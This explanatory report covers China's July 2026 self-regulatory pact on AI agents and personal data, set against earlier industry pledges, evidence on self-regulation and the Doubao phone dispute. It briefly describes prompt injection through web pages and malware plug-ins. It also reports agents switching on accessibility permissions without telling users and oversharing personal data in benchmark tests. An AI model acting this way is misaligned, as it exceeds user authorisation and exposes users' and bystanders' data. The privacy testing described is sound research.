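# The July 2026 Chinese industry pact on AI agents and personal data

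## What an AI agent is, and what an industry pact is in China

In July 2026 the Internet Society of China, a national association of internet companies and research bodies, released the Self-Regulatory Pact on Personal Information Protection for AI Agents (《智能体个人信息保护自律公约》) at a forum in Beijing. The first 31 companies to sign included Baidu, Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance's cloud arm Volcengine, according to TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026). The exact day of the release is uncertain. The forum was part of the China Internet Conference, which ran from 8 to 10 July according to 新华网's *2026中国互联网大会在京开幕* (2026), but 凤凰网科技's *《智能体个人信息保护自律公约》发布 连尚集团等31家企业为首批签署方* (2026) dates the release to 13 July.

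### From chatbot to agent

A chatbot takes in text and gives back text. If a user asks one for flights to Chengdu, it writes a list, and the user then opens the airline's app, enters her details and pays. An AI agent also takes those steps for her. Similarly, China Daily (2026) writes that large language models, the programs behind chatbots, mainly respond to prompts, while agents perceive their surroundings, plan, carry out tasks and use outside tools. At the July conference, Wu Hequan, an engineer and former president of the Internet Society of China, described an agent as a large model with a memory system, tool use and planning added (宫, 2026, *2026（第二十五届）中国互联网大会启幕 算力与Token成为最热关键词*).

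"Memory" here means a store of notes that remains after the conversation ends. A "tool" is any other software the model can operate, such as a search engine, calendar or payment service. "Planning" means breaking a request into steps and changing the later steps when an earlier one fails.

Suppose the same user tells her phone to book Friday's cheapest flight to Chengdu and to let her mother know the arrival time. An agent might check her calendar to see when she is free, find in its memory that she prefers an aisle seat, and open a travel app where she is already logged in. It then fills in her name and identity-card number, pays from her digital wallet, and messages her mother on WeChat. Because the agent uses her accounts, the travel company and WeChat may see its actions as hers. This example is invented, but 人民网's *AI观察｜手机里预装的智能体，要“持证上岗”了* (2026) mentions WeChat replies, takeaway orders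 and flight bookings as jobs for the agents that now come installed on new phones.

With AI agents, personal data mostly passes through more places. In an interview with the newspaper *Science and Technology Daily* (崔, 2026, *热点回应丨智能体安全互联有了自律公约*), Wu contrasted agents with the older internet, where one session made one connection. An agent may keep calling on tools, other models and other agents as it works, which lengthens the chain of exchanges. Tencent's vice-president Zhu Dianjun told the same reporter that data no longer stays inside a single application but moves between models, tools, systems and users. Zhu also described Tencent's own controls, so the remark was partly a sales pitch, but the description of the problem is sound. A person's purchases used to be recorded in a shopping app and her movements in a map app, but an agent with access to both can combine these records without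 any agreement between the companies.

Not every agent handles personal data. 央视新闻's *智能体多场景“上岗” 激活创新创业新动能* (2026), a state television report, describes one agent at Beijing Tiantan Hospital and another at a phone factory, and only the hospital's raises a privacy question. It drafts reports on brain scans, of which the hospital produces 400 to 500 a day. A radiologist needs 15 to 20 minutes to read each scan. The agent writes a draft in under a minute, with overall accuracy of nearly 90%, and doctors then check it. The factory's agent aligns battery covers to within 0.05 millimetres.

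The Chinese government gave its own definition on 8 May 2026, in a policy document on the "standardized application and innovative development" of agents (the Implementation Opinions). Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) gives the definition in English as "intelligent systems capable of autonomous perception, memory, decision-making, interaction, and execution". Of these five abilities, execution most clearly separates agents from chatbots, since many chatbots now also remember earlier conversations. The definition does not specify how much autonomy a system needs, so people could disagree about whether it covers an assistant that fills in a form but waits for the user to press "send".

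On the day of release, an official explained why the government wanted a separate document in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026). The official attributes the risks of agents to their high autonomy and high permissions, and lists the leaking of private data, actions beyond what the user authorised, and loss of control. The government is also promoting the technology. The official cites a target that the State Council, China's cabinet, set in August 2025 for agents, new smart devices and similar applications to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027.

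### Four privacy terms

Most of the vocabulary comes from the Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL), China's general privacy statute, in force since 1 November 2021.

*Personal information* is recorded information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Examples include a delivery address with a phone number, and an order history under an account number that the company can link to a customer. Anonymised information, such as the average delivery time across a city, does not count.

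*Sensitive personal information* is data whose leak or misuse could easily harm a person's dignity, safety or property. Common examples are health records, bank details and phone location records. The brain scans at Tiantan Hospital are also sensitive personal information.

*Minimum necessity* is the rule that a company may collect only the data it needs for its stated purpose. A weather app, for example, needs the user's city but not their contact list.

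*Separate consent* is consent a person gives specifically for one kind of processing. If a pharmacy app wants to pass a user's prescriptions to an insurer, it must ask for consent to that separately, because accepting the general terms of service is not enough.

Agents make the last two especially hard to apply. Minimum necessity depends on someone stating the purpose in advance, but a general agent's purpose is whatever the user asks for next. In the flight example, the agent had good reason to open the calendar, but the calendar may also show a clinic appointment. The mother's contact details are also personal information, and she did not consent to their use.

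### The Internet Society of China and the government bodies around it

More than 70 network carriers, internet providers, equipment makers, research institutes and other sponsors founded the Internet Society of China on 25 May 2001, and it has over 1,200 members (Internet Society of China, 2020). It runs the annual China Internet Conference. In its profile for the UN's Internet Governance Forum, the society describes itself as non-profit and non-governmental, and lists industry self-regulation among its main lines of work. It has a standing committee for self-regulation.

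The Internet Society of China is non-governmental only in a qualified sense. Its founding articles of association (Internet Society of China, 2001) place its work under the guidance of the Ministry of Information Industry, the predecessor of today's industry ministry. Any change to the articles needs approval from the society's supervising authorities. The society's listed tasks include publicising state policy to members, conveying members' wishes to the government, and drawing up and implementing self-discipline agreements for the industry. The society may have amended these articles since 2001.

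Some of the society's officers previously held senior posts in the industry ministry. Shang Bing, a past president, had been a vice-minister there and chairman of the state-owned carrier China Mobile. Zhao Zhiguo, a current vice-president, is a former chief engineer of the ministry (王 and 张, 2026). The current president, Yang Jie, opened the July conference, where the ministry's present chief engineer also spoke. A company that receives a draft pact from the society therefore has some reason to read it as a sign of what the ministry wants, even though the ministry has not ordered anything.

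In May 2026, before the pact came out, the society also set up a working group on the "agent internet". Its 35 initial members ranged from model developers to phone makers. 环球网's *2026中国互联网大会｜裴玮：智能体正成为AI产业化落地的关键载体* (2026) lists the group's four teams, including one for industry self-discipline and one for protecting users' rights.

Three government bodies recur in the story of the pact:

- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), or the industry ministry, oversees telecommunications and the technology industry.
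- The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is a research institute under that ministry. It has no power to fine anyone, but it supplies much of the technical expertise. Its chief engineer, Wei Ran, explained the July pact's main points at the launch, which officials from the ministry and from the national market regulator attended, according to 雷峰网's *《智能体个人信息保护自律公约》发布 31家企业共促AI生态规范* (2026).
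- The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the main regulator of online content and data. It doubles as the office of a central commission on cyberspace affairs.

The CAC has its own association, the China Federation of Internet Societies, which was established under its "direct leadership", according to USITO's *China Federation of Internet Societies Established*. The federation helped organise a second, broader pact on agents in November 2026, according to 财经网's *中国信通院、腾讯、蚂蚁、阿里、抖音等共同起草发布智能体发展自律公约* (2026). Chinese companies can therefore face requests for self-regulation both from bodies close to the industry ministry and from bodies close to the CAC.

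### Which instruments bind

Chinese authorities steer technology companies with documents of very different force, and the titles do not always make the difference plain to an outsider.

| Instrument | Who issues it | Example | Does it bind companies? | Who can punish a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | PIPL | Yes | Regulators and courts |
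| Administrative regulation | State Council | Regulations on network data security, in force since January 2025 | Yes | Regulators and courts |
| Departmental rule | Ministries and agencies such as the CAC | Interim measures on human-like AI services, in force since July 2026 | Yes | The responsible agencies, within limits that higher law sets |
| Policy opinion | One or more government bodies | Implementation Opinions of May 2026 | Not by itself | Nobody, for that breach alone |
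| National standard | State standards authorities | Seven standards on connecting agents, June 2026 | Only if the standard is mandatory | Regulators, for mandatory standards |
| Practice guideline | Secretariat of the national cybersecurity standards committee | Guide to deploying agents securely, July 2026 | No | Nobody |
| Industry pact | An industry association | The July pact | Only as a promise by those who sign | The association, among its own members |

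China had no general AI law in July 2026. *人工智能月刊* (2026), the monthly digest of the Beijing law firm 植德律师事务所, reports that the state planning agency called that month for faster work on one. Regulators were already acting against AI products without such a law. The same digest reports that the first phase of a CAC clean-up campaign had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules.

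The most important distinction is between departmental rules and the documents ranked below them, such as policy opinions. Under China's Administrative Penalty Law, only laws, regulations and rules can create penalties, so a policy opinion cannot. Opinions set out the state's direction for an industry, for officials and companies to follow. MIIT's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*, another such document, is an industrial policy plan for getting AI into factories. But the bodies that sign an opinion often have the power to write binding rules later, and companies know it.

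The May opinions also support the weaker instruments. In the translation by the newsletter Sinocism, they call for a governance system that includes "industry self-discipline and self-governance", and they support mandatory standards for agents in healthcare, transport, media and public security. The government has thus asked for self-regulation, and 财经网 describes the November pact as carrying out the opinions' task of strengthening industry self-discipline.

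Companies must follow mandatory national standards, but recommended ones are voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them. The seven agent standards of June 2026 cover matters such as identity codes for agents, how agents find one another, and how they call tools. *工业和信息化部：依托标准牵引智能体技术创新* (周, 2026) reported that the industry ministry had brought in more than 70 companies, universities and institutes to write them. Standards for auditing agents were still missing in July, and a deputy head of the institute behind the series named them as a next step. This gap matters for privacy because, without an agreed way to audit an agent, it is hard to show afterwards which data it read.

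Practice guidelines have no legal force, but other bodies borrow from them. Hong Kong's privacy commissioner, the 私隱專員公署 (2026), based a security checklist for agent users on the mainland committee's July guide. The checklist's first item is to define the purposes for which the agent will collect and process personal data.

DoNews' *智能体自律公约发布，跨系统协作重视信任与安全* (2026) states that the November agreement has no compulsory force and that its effect depends on whether companies build the rules into their products. DoNews was reposting a commentary from a company-data service, which is a weak source, but the point follows from the type of document and applies to the July pact as well. The society itself can do little to discipline members. Under its 2001 articles, the standing council can cancel the membership of anyone who seriously violates them, and must announce the cancellation. The articles provide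 for no fines, and members may leave at any time. Regulators can step in if a company breaks a promise in the pact and also breaks the PIPL by doing so, but they would act on the statute, which applies equally to companies that never signed.

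## Earlier pledges by China's internet industry, 2002 to early 2026

### The Public Pledge of 2002

In 2002, Chinese internet companies began signing the Internet Society of China's *Public Pledge of Self-Regulation and Professional Ethics for China's Internet Industry*. Under Article 8, signatories promise to keep users' information confidential and to use it only as they have promised those users. This resembles a principle now found in most privacy laws, that data given for one purpose should not be used for another. But each company decides what to promise its users, so a company that said very little about how it would use their data accepted very few limits on that use.

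More of the pledge concerns what people may read and post. In Article 9, website operators promise not to spread information that endangers state security, disrupts social stability or promotes superstition, and to monitor what their users publish and remove any such information. In Article 10, internet access providers promise to inspect domestic and foreign sites and block those that spread "harmful information".

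These content clauses can be criticized because their categories are so broad that a cautious company will remove too much, and because the pledge gives people whose posts are removed no right of appeal. Article 9 may largely repeat state regulations that websites already had to follow. If so, the companies that signed were agreeing to help enforce the state's rules rather than holding themselves to a higher standard.

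The society itself enforces the pledge. Any signatory can report another, and the society can also open an investigation on its own. It gives its findings to all the signatories. If it confirms a breach that has done harm, it can circulate a criticism among the signatories or, at most, expel the company from the pledge. Article 28 lets companies leave whenever they like, so expulsion has the same effect as resigning. The pledge provides for no fines or compensation, and gives users no way to start an investigation. Outsiders might notice an expulsion, because the society promises to publish regular lists of who has joined and left.

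Article 29 lets signatories write narrower agreements for particular parts of the industry. Most of the later pledges are similarly narrow, each dealing with a single subject.

### The AI safety commitments, December 2024 to January 2026

In December 2024, 17 companies signed the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). The signatories included Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Huawei, DeepSeek and ByteDance's Volcengine. CAICT, the industry ministry's research institute, runs the alliance's secretariat and drafted the text.

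Each company makes six commitments. It promises to name a person responsible for AI safety and set up a team, and to have specialists attack its models before release to find weaknesses ("red-teaming"). It also promises to protect its data, secure its infrastructure, publish its models' abilities and limits, and study the risks of new applications. The text gives agents as an example.

The third commitment, on data, covers user privacy. Companies promise to encrypt the data they handle in operation, control who can access it, and stop models from revealing it without authorisation. These measures guard against leaks, but the commitment does not limit how much data a company may collect, so an agent that copied a user's whole calendar into encrypted storage would not break it.

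Some of the promises are easy to check, such as having a named safety chief. Others are hard to break, such as setting "realistic safety risk baselines", because each company chooses its own. The signatories accept "the oversight of all stakeholders", but the text specifies no oversight body or penalty.

The commitments drew partly on an international precedent. Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that they closely resemble the Seoul Commitments, which AI developers from several countries made at a summit in 2024. Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign the Seoul Commitments at the summit itself.

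CAICT and several research institutions presented a revised version, the China AI Security and Safety Commitments Framework, in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. The new text, which IT之家 (2025) printed in full, has a seventh commitment on international cooperation. Concordia AI compared the two versions in *Special Edition* (2025), a newsletter on AI safety in China, and found that the drafters widened the sixth commitment to cover preventing "frontier" risks. They also removed its mention of agents, so the new text did not mention agents at all.

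CAICT said at the launch that it would work with signatories to put the framework into practice through disclosure and testing. By January 2026, according to CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), 22 companies had signed, and 18 had disclosed what they were doing in July 2025. The disclosures produced a public list of 43 practices, including how companies organise their safety teams, run red-team tests and respond to emergencies. Concordia AI called the disclosures "relatively generic" and found little detail about any individual company.

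The testing is much less advanced. In the January report, CAICT describes tests to confirm the companies' disclosures as future work and concedes that the industry has not agreed on what to test or how. CAICT does run a safety benchmark with more than 30 other organisations and over a million test items, but it measures how models respond to prompts and cannot show whether a company encrypts its users' files. CAICT also lacks independence, since it drafted the commitments, promotes them, collects the disclosures and reports on progress. It thanks Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu for their help with the report.

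American companies' promises have a similar weakness. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) recommends that companies disclose how they meet their public commitments in a way others can verify. The Chinese signatories have mostly made disclosures, but outsiders cannot yet verify them.

*Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025) was harsher. It said that DeepSeek, a signatory in 2024, was "conspicuously absent" from the second round. A reader replied under the article that the framework was a plan for future work, which companies had not yet signed, and that DeepSeek had just disclosed its practices under the original commitments. The reader is probably closer to the truth on this point. The framework's text presents it as an initiative of the research network's members, and Concordia AI counted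 five new companies joining the original 17, without mentioning any departures. The article also made a more serious charge, that none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul Commitments had fulfilled them, though it described compliance in the rest of the world as patchy.

### Data links and prices, October 2025 and April 2026

The Internet Society of China's convention of 24 October 2025 concerned how platforms connect to one another. MLex's *China launches industry pact to address 'walled gardens' at online platforms* (2025) lists Tencent, Douyin, Baidu and companies affiliated with Alibaba among the signatories. A "walled garden" is a platform that makes it hard for its users to reach a rival's services. The same barriers hinder AI agents that work across several apps.

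The law firm Bird & Bird's monthly bulletin *China Cybersecurity and Data Protection* (2025) counts 61 signatories, including 32 local internet associations, so at most 29 were companies. The signatories agreed, under the industry ministry's guidance, to let users switch easily to other companies' services, to recognise and open links from outside, and to gradually exchange data with each other.

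The convention also allows platforms to exchange only the minimum data necessary, and only with the user's authorisation or where the law permits it. Users can switch the connection off. Platforms are to set up security systems, emergency plans and convenient channels for complaints. These privacy terms are more specific than anything on user data in the 2002 pledge. However, platforms can limit how far they open up. They may restrict outside services for a "justifiable" reason, and they need only open links "subject to security". Bird & Bird mentions no outside checks or penalties.

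The society's April 2026 initiative on platform pricing may be weaker still. GMT8 Press' *The China Internet Association has issued the Internet Platform Price Behavior Self-discipline* (2026) lists the initiative's seven points but names no signatories, no one to check compliance and no penalty. Most of the points protect merchants and shoppers from unfair pricing. Under the initiative, for instance, platforms should not force merchants to offer their lowest price on the internet, or sell below cost to disrupt the market. They should also make it easy to cancel automatic renewals.

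One point directly relevant to personal data is that platforms should not use data and algorithms to charge people "unreasonable" different prices under the same trading conditions. For example, a travel app might charge a loyal customer more for a hotel room because her order history suggests she will pay. The word "unreasonable" is difficult to apply because a discount for new customers also gives people different prices. Neither the convention nor the initiative appears to have led to a published report on compliance.

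### How a pledge without penalties can work, and how it can fail

Companies that share a reputation have a reason to regulate themselves, because one company's scandal can bring strict rules on all its competitors. Nash studied environmental codes in American trade associations and found that the codes appeared in industries that the public and government saw as unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking self-control.

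King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* describes several ways a pledge might change behaviour. An association can embarrass a company that lags behind, even in a closed meeting of chief executives. The 2002 pledge provides for this kind of pressure by having the society circulate criticism among the signatories. Companies may also come to see the promised conduct as normal, or learn better methods from one another. The best argument for CAICT's list of 43 practices is that companies could learn from it. Even a generic description, which gives a regulator little information, could help a smaller company that has never run a red-team test.

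The threat of regulation is probably stronger than any of these. King and Lenox contrast the chemical industry with American nuclear power, where operators check one another's plants through an association, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. The association twice passed its assessment to the government regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case. They cite the political scientist Joseph Rees, who called the regulator the "gorilla in the closet" and judged the scheme highly successful.

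Chinese regulators have often been visibly involved when companies made pledges. In 2021 platforms including Weibo and Tencent Video promised more self-discipline over online content a month after regulators had cracked down on celebrity fan culture, according to the Bangkok Post's *Chinese platforms agree on 'healthy' cyberspace*. In July 2021, 33 technology companies signed a pact on "antitrust self-discipline", which TechNode's *Chinese tech giants pledge fair competition amid antitrust push* (2021) reported as part of a wider campaign against monopolies. PYMNTS reported that companies had drafted the pact with a CAICT centre and signed it at the Internet Society's annual conference. Companies may have signed to show regulators goodwill. They may also have learned from the pact what regulators would look for next, which could change their behaviour even if nobody enforced it.

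The case against pledges also starts from the industry's shared reputation. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, describes three problems. Every company benefits from the industry's good reputation, so each is tempted to leave the costly work to others (free riding). Companies with poor records have the most to gain from a respectable label and may be the keenest to join (adverse selection). A member that nobody inspects can appear to follow the code while skipping the expensive parts (moral hazard).

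Vague duties make this easier. King and Lenox cite a chemical industry code that required "ongoing reduction" of waste without stating how much. A company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Similarly, the October 2025 convention asks platforms to exchange data "gradually" but sets no deadline they could miss.

### The evidence from Responsible Care

The best evidence on these arguments comes from Responsible Care, a programme of the American chemical industry. The industry's trade association started it in 1989, after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. All members had to take part. They adopted six codes with over 100 management practices and assessed their own progress each year. A board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The programme didn't require anyone outside the company to check the assessment,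 and at the time of the study the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

King and Lenox could study the results because American law requires factories to report their toxic emissions. They used reports for 1987 to 1996 from 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms, and weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity. They then estimated how much a facility of a given size and type would normally emit each year, and measured how far each facility was above or below that level. The sample included 130 Responsible Care member firms in 1990 and 160 in 1996. These members were mostly large and owned about a third of the facilities.

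Firms that polluted more than others in their industry were more likely to be members, as adverse selection would predict. Members also improved more slowly than non-members, but the gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms. They therefore advised caution about claiming that the programme did harm, though they found no sign that it helped its members.

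The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. After 1990, non-members made cuts faster than before, while members kept roughly their earlier pace. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have drawn public attention to the firms outside it. If so, a pledge can do some good even if the companies that sign it don't change.

Comparing members with non-members can mislead. Members may have joined because they had the hardest clean-up jobs and wanted help, in which case slow progress would not show that the programme failed. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to remove this bias in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, using data on 2,735 plants owned by 1,523 firms from 1988 to 2001. They looked for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant in question. Suppose Dow Chemical joins because of local pressure on its plant in New Jersey.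 Its plant in Louisiana then becomes a member too, for reasons unrelated to pollution in Louisiana. Comparing such plants with similar ones outside the programme is a fairer test, provided that cleaner technology does not spread from one Dow plant to another.

They found no average reduction in pollution per employee, their rough proxy for pollution per unit of output. In several versions of the analysis, members' toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee rose by 7 to 9% relative to comparable plants. The average for all plants was falling by about 6% a year, so joining offset roughly one year of that decline. A small group of plants improved because of the programme, but a much larger group got worse.

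Both studies cover the years before outside certification was introduced. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Overview* states that companies must now undergo third-party audits. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King has since listed impartial checks among the marks of successful programmes, along with pressure from government or campaign groups.

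There seems to be no comparable study of a Chinese internet or privacy pledge, and the American results may not apply in China. The Internet Society of China has close backing from a ministry, which makes the threat of regulation more believable. In October 2025, the same month as the interconnection convention, the industry ministry publicly named 20 smart devices and 42 apps and software kits for violating users' rights, according to Bird & Bird. But if signatories' behaviour improves after a pledge, these inspections may be the cause, rather than the pledge itself.

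These public lists could still support a rough version of King and Lenox's test. A researcher could compare how often regulators named apps from signatories and from similar companies that had not signed, before and after a pledge. This would be better evidence than the companies' descriptions of themselves, though it would miss violations that inspectors never found, and regulators may choose their targets for political reasons.

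## Agents that use people's phones and accounts, late 2025 to mid-2026

The October 2025 convention concerned platforms that had agreed to connect to one another. An AI agent doesn't need such an agreement, because it can use an app as a customer does, by reading the screen and tapping. In December 2025 ByteDance put such an agent on a phone, and within days WeChat, two of Alibaba's apps and two state banks had restricted it. Three months later Chinese security agencies were warning the public about another agent, OpenClaw, which people were installing on their own computers.

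### How an agent reaches personal data

Many assistants on Chinese phones work from screenshots. A model identifies the text and buttons in each image, and software simulates a tap in the right place. The assistants of early 2025 sent much of this work to the cloud, according to 韩's *便捷背后存在信息泄露风险，手机智能助手应该怎么用？* (2025), a report for the newspaper *Legal Daily*. A screenshot contains everything visible, so a request about a restaurant can also upload the preview of a colleague's message. The company behind the assistant receives the image, and so does the model's supplier if that is a different company. *PriMobiBench* (Cen, Cong and colleagues, 2026) notes that cloud model services may keep such material for up to 30 days by default in the logs they use to detect abuse.

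Some agents also use Android's accessibility permission, which exists to help people with disabilities, for example by reading text aloud or tapping for them. Software with this permission can read everything on the screen in any app and press the buttons. Yang Zijiang, a Beijing lawyer, told Han that this exposes chats, addresses and even passwords as users type them. He added that malicious programs had long used the same permission to steal payment passwords and empty digital wallets. Some phones required the user to turn the permission on, others had it on by default, and a few offered no way to turn it off.

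A Chinese think tank, the Nanfang Compliance Technology Research Institute, later examined six phones with AI agents. Sacks (2026), in *China's Agentic AI Controversy*, reports that the agents turned on the accessibility permission without notifying users. Some turned it off after finishing a task, but others left it on after using it to hail a car on Didi.

An official interface, which the app's company builds for outside software, exposes much less. The agent sends a structured request through it and gets back an answer. To start a WeChat call, for instance, the agent only has to send the instruction and the contact's name. The agent's company and the app's company may both hold a record of the request, but neither needs a picture of the screen. The drawback is that the app's company decides which agents to admit and what they may ask for. When Sacks wrote in March 2026, the map app Gaode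 supported a common protocol for such connections, but Meituan, a major food-delivery company, did not.

Agents on computers often work through stored logins. *OpenClaw安全性风险全链路分析及提示*, a security guide on a Chinese college's website, says that for its full range of functions OpenClaw needs passwords, the keys that let software use online services, browser history, cookies (the small files that keep a browser logged in) and access to all the computer's files. Anyone who steals the passwords, keys or cookies can enter the accounts without the agent. OpenClaw also stores its keys unencrypted by default, according to *关于OpenClaw等开源AI智能体网络安全风险排查*, a checklist from the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences.

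An agent with long-term memory creates a new store of data in addition to the existing ones it can access. OpenClaw can recall exchanges from weeks or months earlier. *Security requirements for action of artificial intelligence agent* (2025), a voluntary standard from the China Software Industry Association, lists preferred hotels and airlines, favourite shops and diet among the user habits an agent may learn. A diet can point to a religion or an illness that the user never mentioned. Anyone who can open the memory can draw the same conclusion, including the company that runs the agent and someone who picks up the unlocked phone.

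Many agents accept third-party plug-ins, and even a legitimate plug-in gives its developer's software access to the data it handles. A university notice, *关于OpenClaw智能体软件的安全使用提示*, warns that some of OpenClaw's plug-ins are confirmed malware that can steal keys or install a back door. A web page can do similar damage through prompt injection, in which the agent reads and follows instructions hidden in the page.

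### Ordering dinner, step by step

Suppose a user's phone has an AI agent that reads the screen, relies on a model in the cloud and has its memory switched on. She tells it, "Order dinner for me and Chen from the usual place, and send it to Chen's flat."

| Step | What the agent reads | What goes to the cloud | What may stay stored | Who else receives data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The user makes the request | Her words, including Chen's name | The request, as sound or text | A record of the command | Nobody |
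| 2. The agent looks for Chen's address | Chen's messages, and previews of other people's chats | Screenshots of the chats | Chen's address, in the agent's memory | Nobody |
| 3. It opens the delivery app | Saved addresses, past orders, any notification that pops up | A screenshot of each page | Her search, in the delivery company's records | The delivery company |
| 4. It fills in the order | Chen's phone number and his peanut allergy | Screenshots of the form | The order, at the delivery company and the restaurant | The restaurant and the courier |
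| 5. The user approves and pays | The price, and perhaps a card number or balance | A screenshot, unless the agent pauses | A record of the payment | The payment company |
| 6. The agent tracks the delivery | The courier's name, number and location | More screenshots | A note that Chen cannot eat peanuts | Nobody |

Even if the user ordered by hand, the restaurant would learn about Chen's allergy and the courier would need the address. The agent adds a copy of her screens in the cloud and a memory that links her chats to her purchases. Chen, the courier and anyone whose message appeared on her screen never agreed to the agent's use of their data, and neither did the mother in the flight example. Chen's allergy is also sensitive personal information. Chinese law already imposed duties at several of these steps.

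Minimum necessity is hardest to apply in step 2, because the agent has to read other messages to find the one that contains the address. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) lists this among the remaining challenges, because an agent needs narrow permissions before anyone knows exactly what data the task requires, and asking the user at every turn would be a burden.

For the later steps, an official interface would let the agent send the dishes and address to the delivery company and receive a price and arrival time, without screenshots of past orders or the courier's details. The agent would still have to find Chen's address.

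The software association's standard also treats placing an order as a sensitive action, for which the agent must show a reminder and let the user stop it. The standard says an agent should not make payments for the user at all, though agents with their own means of payment would later test this limit.

### How often agents disclose more than they need to

In *Do Phone-Use Agents Respect Your Privacy?*, Tang, Ji and colleagues (2026) measured what agents disclose in practice. Real apps do not reveal what an agent types into each box, so the researchers built ten imitation Android apps, including one for food delivery, that record every entry even if the agent later deletes it. Five models attempted 300 tasks, such as booking an appointment or placing an order.

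Explicit rules let the agents use some facts about the fictional user freely, such as a name, but required them to ask before using others, such as a phone number. The simulated user always agreed, so the experiment tested whether agents held back on their own.

The researchers tested in three ways whether agents would give out personal data unnecessarily. In the first, a form had an optional box for protected data, such as an insurance number, right after a required one. In the second, a promotional box contained a second request for a phone number or email address that the agent already had. In the third, an optional box for a personal detail, such as a date of birth, sat between required ones. The researchers gave each run a privacy score from 0 to 1, averaged over the tests the agent reached, and counted 0.7 as acceptable.

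| Model | Tasks completed | Tasks completed with acceptable privacy | Share of completed tasks that fell short on privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 82.8% | 47.2% | 43% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus (Alibaba) | 76.0% | 47.6% | 37% |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | 65.2% | 45.2% | 31% |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 (ByteDance) | 57.2% | 31.2% | 45% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 50.4% | 22.0% | 56% |

The last column is the third divided by the second. Even the most restrained model, Kimi, fell short in nearly a third of the tasks it completed. All five models did worst on the optional details, which they had and entered in the form without being misled by a deceptive box or a confusing permission. Tang and colleagues attribute this to a bias towards completing things. In the food-delivery app, the main problem was the promotional boxes, which agents avoided only about 40% of the time on average.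 The paper also gives the example of a real KFC order, in which an agent may log in with the user's phone number without asking and then enter it again in a coupon pop-up.

These rates do not measure how often agents overshare in everyday use, because the researchers deliberately gave them opportunities to do so. The models also date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones may behave differently. The researchers may have a conflict of interest, because several of them, including two of the four corresponding authors, work on Tencent's Hunyuan models, which compete with Doubao and Qwen. They tested no Hunyuan model. But they published the code, the apps and the agents' recorded actions, so ByteDance or anyone else can repeat the test.

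*AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, 2025) had earlier found a similar result in tests of web agents built on GPT-4, Llama-3 and Claude, which were prone to using sensitive information that a task did not require. Instructions in the prompt reduced the leakage. Watching the agents work was also a more realistic test than asking the models questions about privacy, which is a reason to be wary when a company cites its model's good answers as evidence that its agent protects personal data.

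Cen and colleagues tested what someone could learn from an agent's screenshots. They invented 50 people, placed their details in screens from 16 apps, and had models look for 25 kinds of information, from identity to health and finances. The models extracted sensitive details with a success rate of up to 82.5%. They also inferred a person's profile from scattered clues, such as which apps were installed, in about 70% of cases.

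The experiment measures the risk from a dishonest or careless company, but it does not show that any company builds such profiles. It also tested software that masked private details the task did not need before the screenshots left the phone. Masking reduced profiling success by up to 58%. The agents' performance dropped by about 8%, which would be a small loss for many tasks.

### The Doubao phone

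WeChat and the phone makers had argued over assistants before ByteDance became involved. Cheng's *WeChat opens the door to phone-based AI agents, on its own terms* recounts that in 2023 and 2024 Honor and Xiaomi advertised assistants that could send money or place calls in WeChat by simulating taps, and that WeChat soon blocked them. In April 2025 WeChat warned users against third-party tools that could read their chat records.

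On 1 December 2025, ByteDance and the phone maker ZTE launched the Nubia M153, a prototype priced at 3,499 yuan (about $495) with the Doubao assistant built into its operating system. Caixin Global's *In Depth* (2025) describes a demonstration video in which the assistant compared prices across shopping apps and booked restaurants. It could operate Taobao, JD.com and Pinduoduo, which compete with ByteDance's own shopping business. ZTE had given the assistant a system permission called INJECT_EVENTS, which lets software produce taps that an app cannot distinguish from a person's.

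By 3 December, users were reporting that WeChat had logged them out with a message about an abnormal login environment. The apps of Agricultural Bank of China and China Construction Bank told customers to turn the assistant off before continuing, according to Yicai Global's *WeChat, Some Chinese Banking Apps Block Access to ByteDance's New AI Agent*. Taobao and Alipay, both linked to Alibaba, also imposed limits.

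ByteDance made several concessions. It disabled the assistant's control of WeChat, and on 5 December it announced further limits on using the assistant in banking and payment apps, in competitive games and to collect reward points automatically. In the same statement, reported by China Daily (2025), it asked for clearer rules and objected to a "one-size-fits-all approach" that would deny users their right to use AI. Some media then reported that regulators had summoned ByteDance's executives. TechNode's *ByteDance denies reports of regulatory meeting over Doubao AI phone* (2025) cites a source familiar with the matter who called this untrue. Sacks, who visited Beijing at the time, heard from industry contacts that regulators were watching how people used the phone before deciding whether to intervene.

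Users also had worries. A video that spread widely and then disappeared showed a user's bank balance on the phone and on other devices logged in to Doubao. If the video was genuine, an image of the balance had left the phone. The video did not show whether ByteDance kept the image or trained a model on it.

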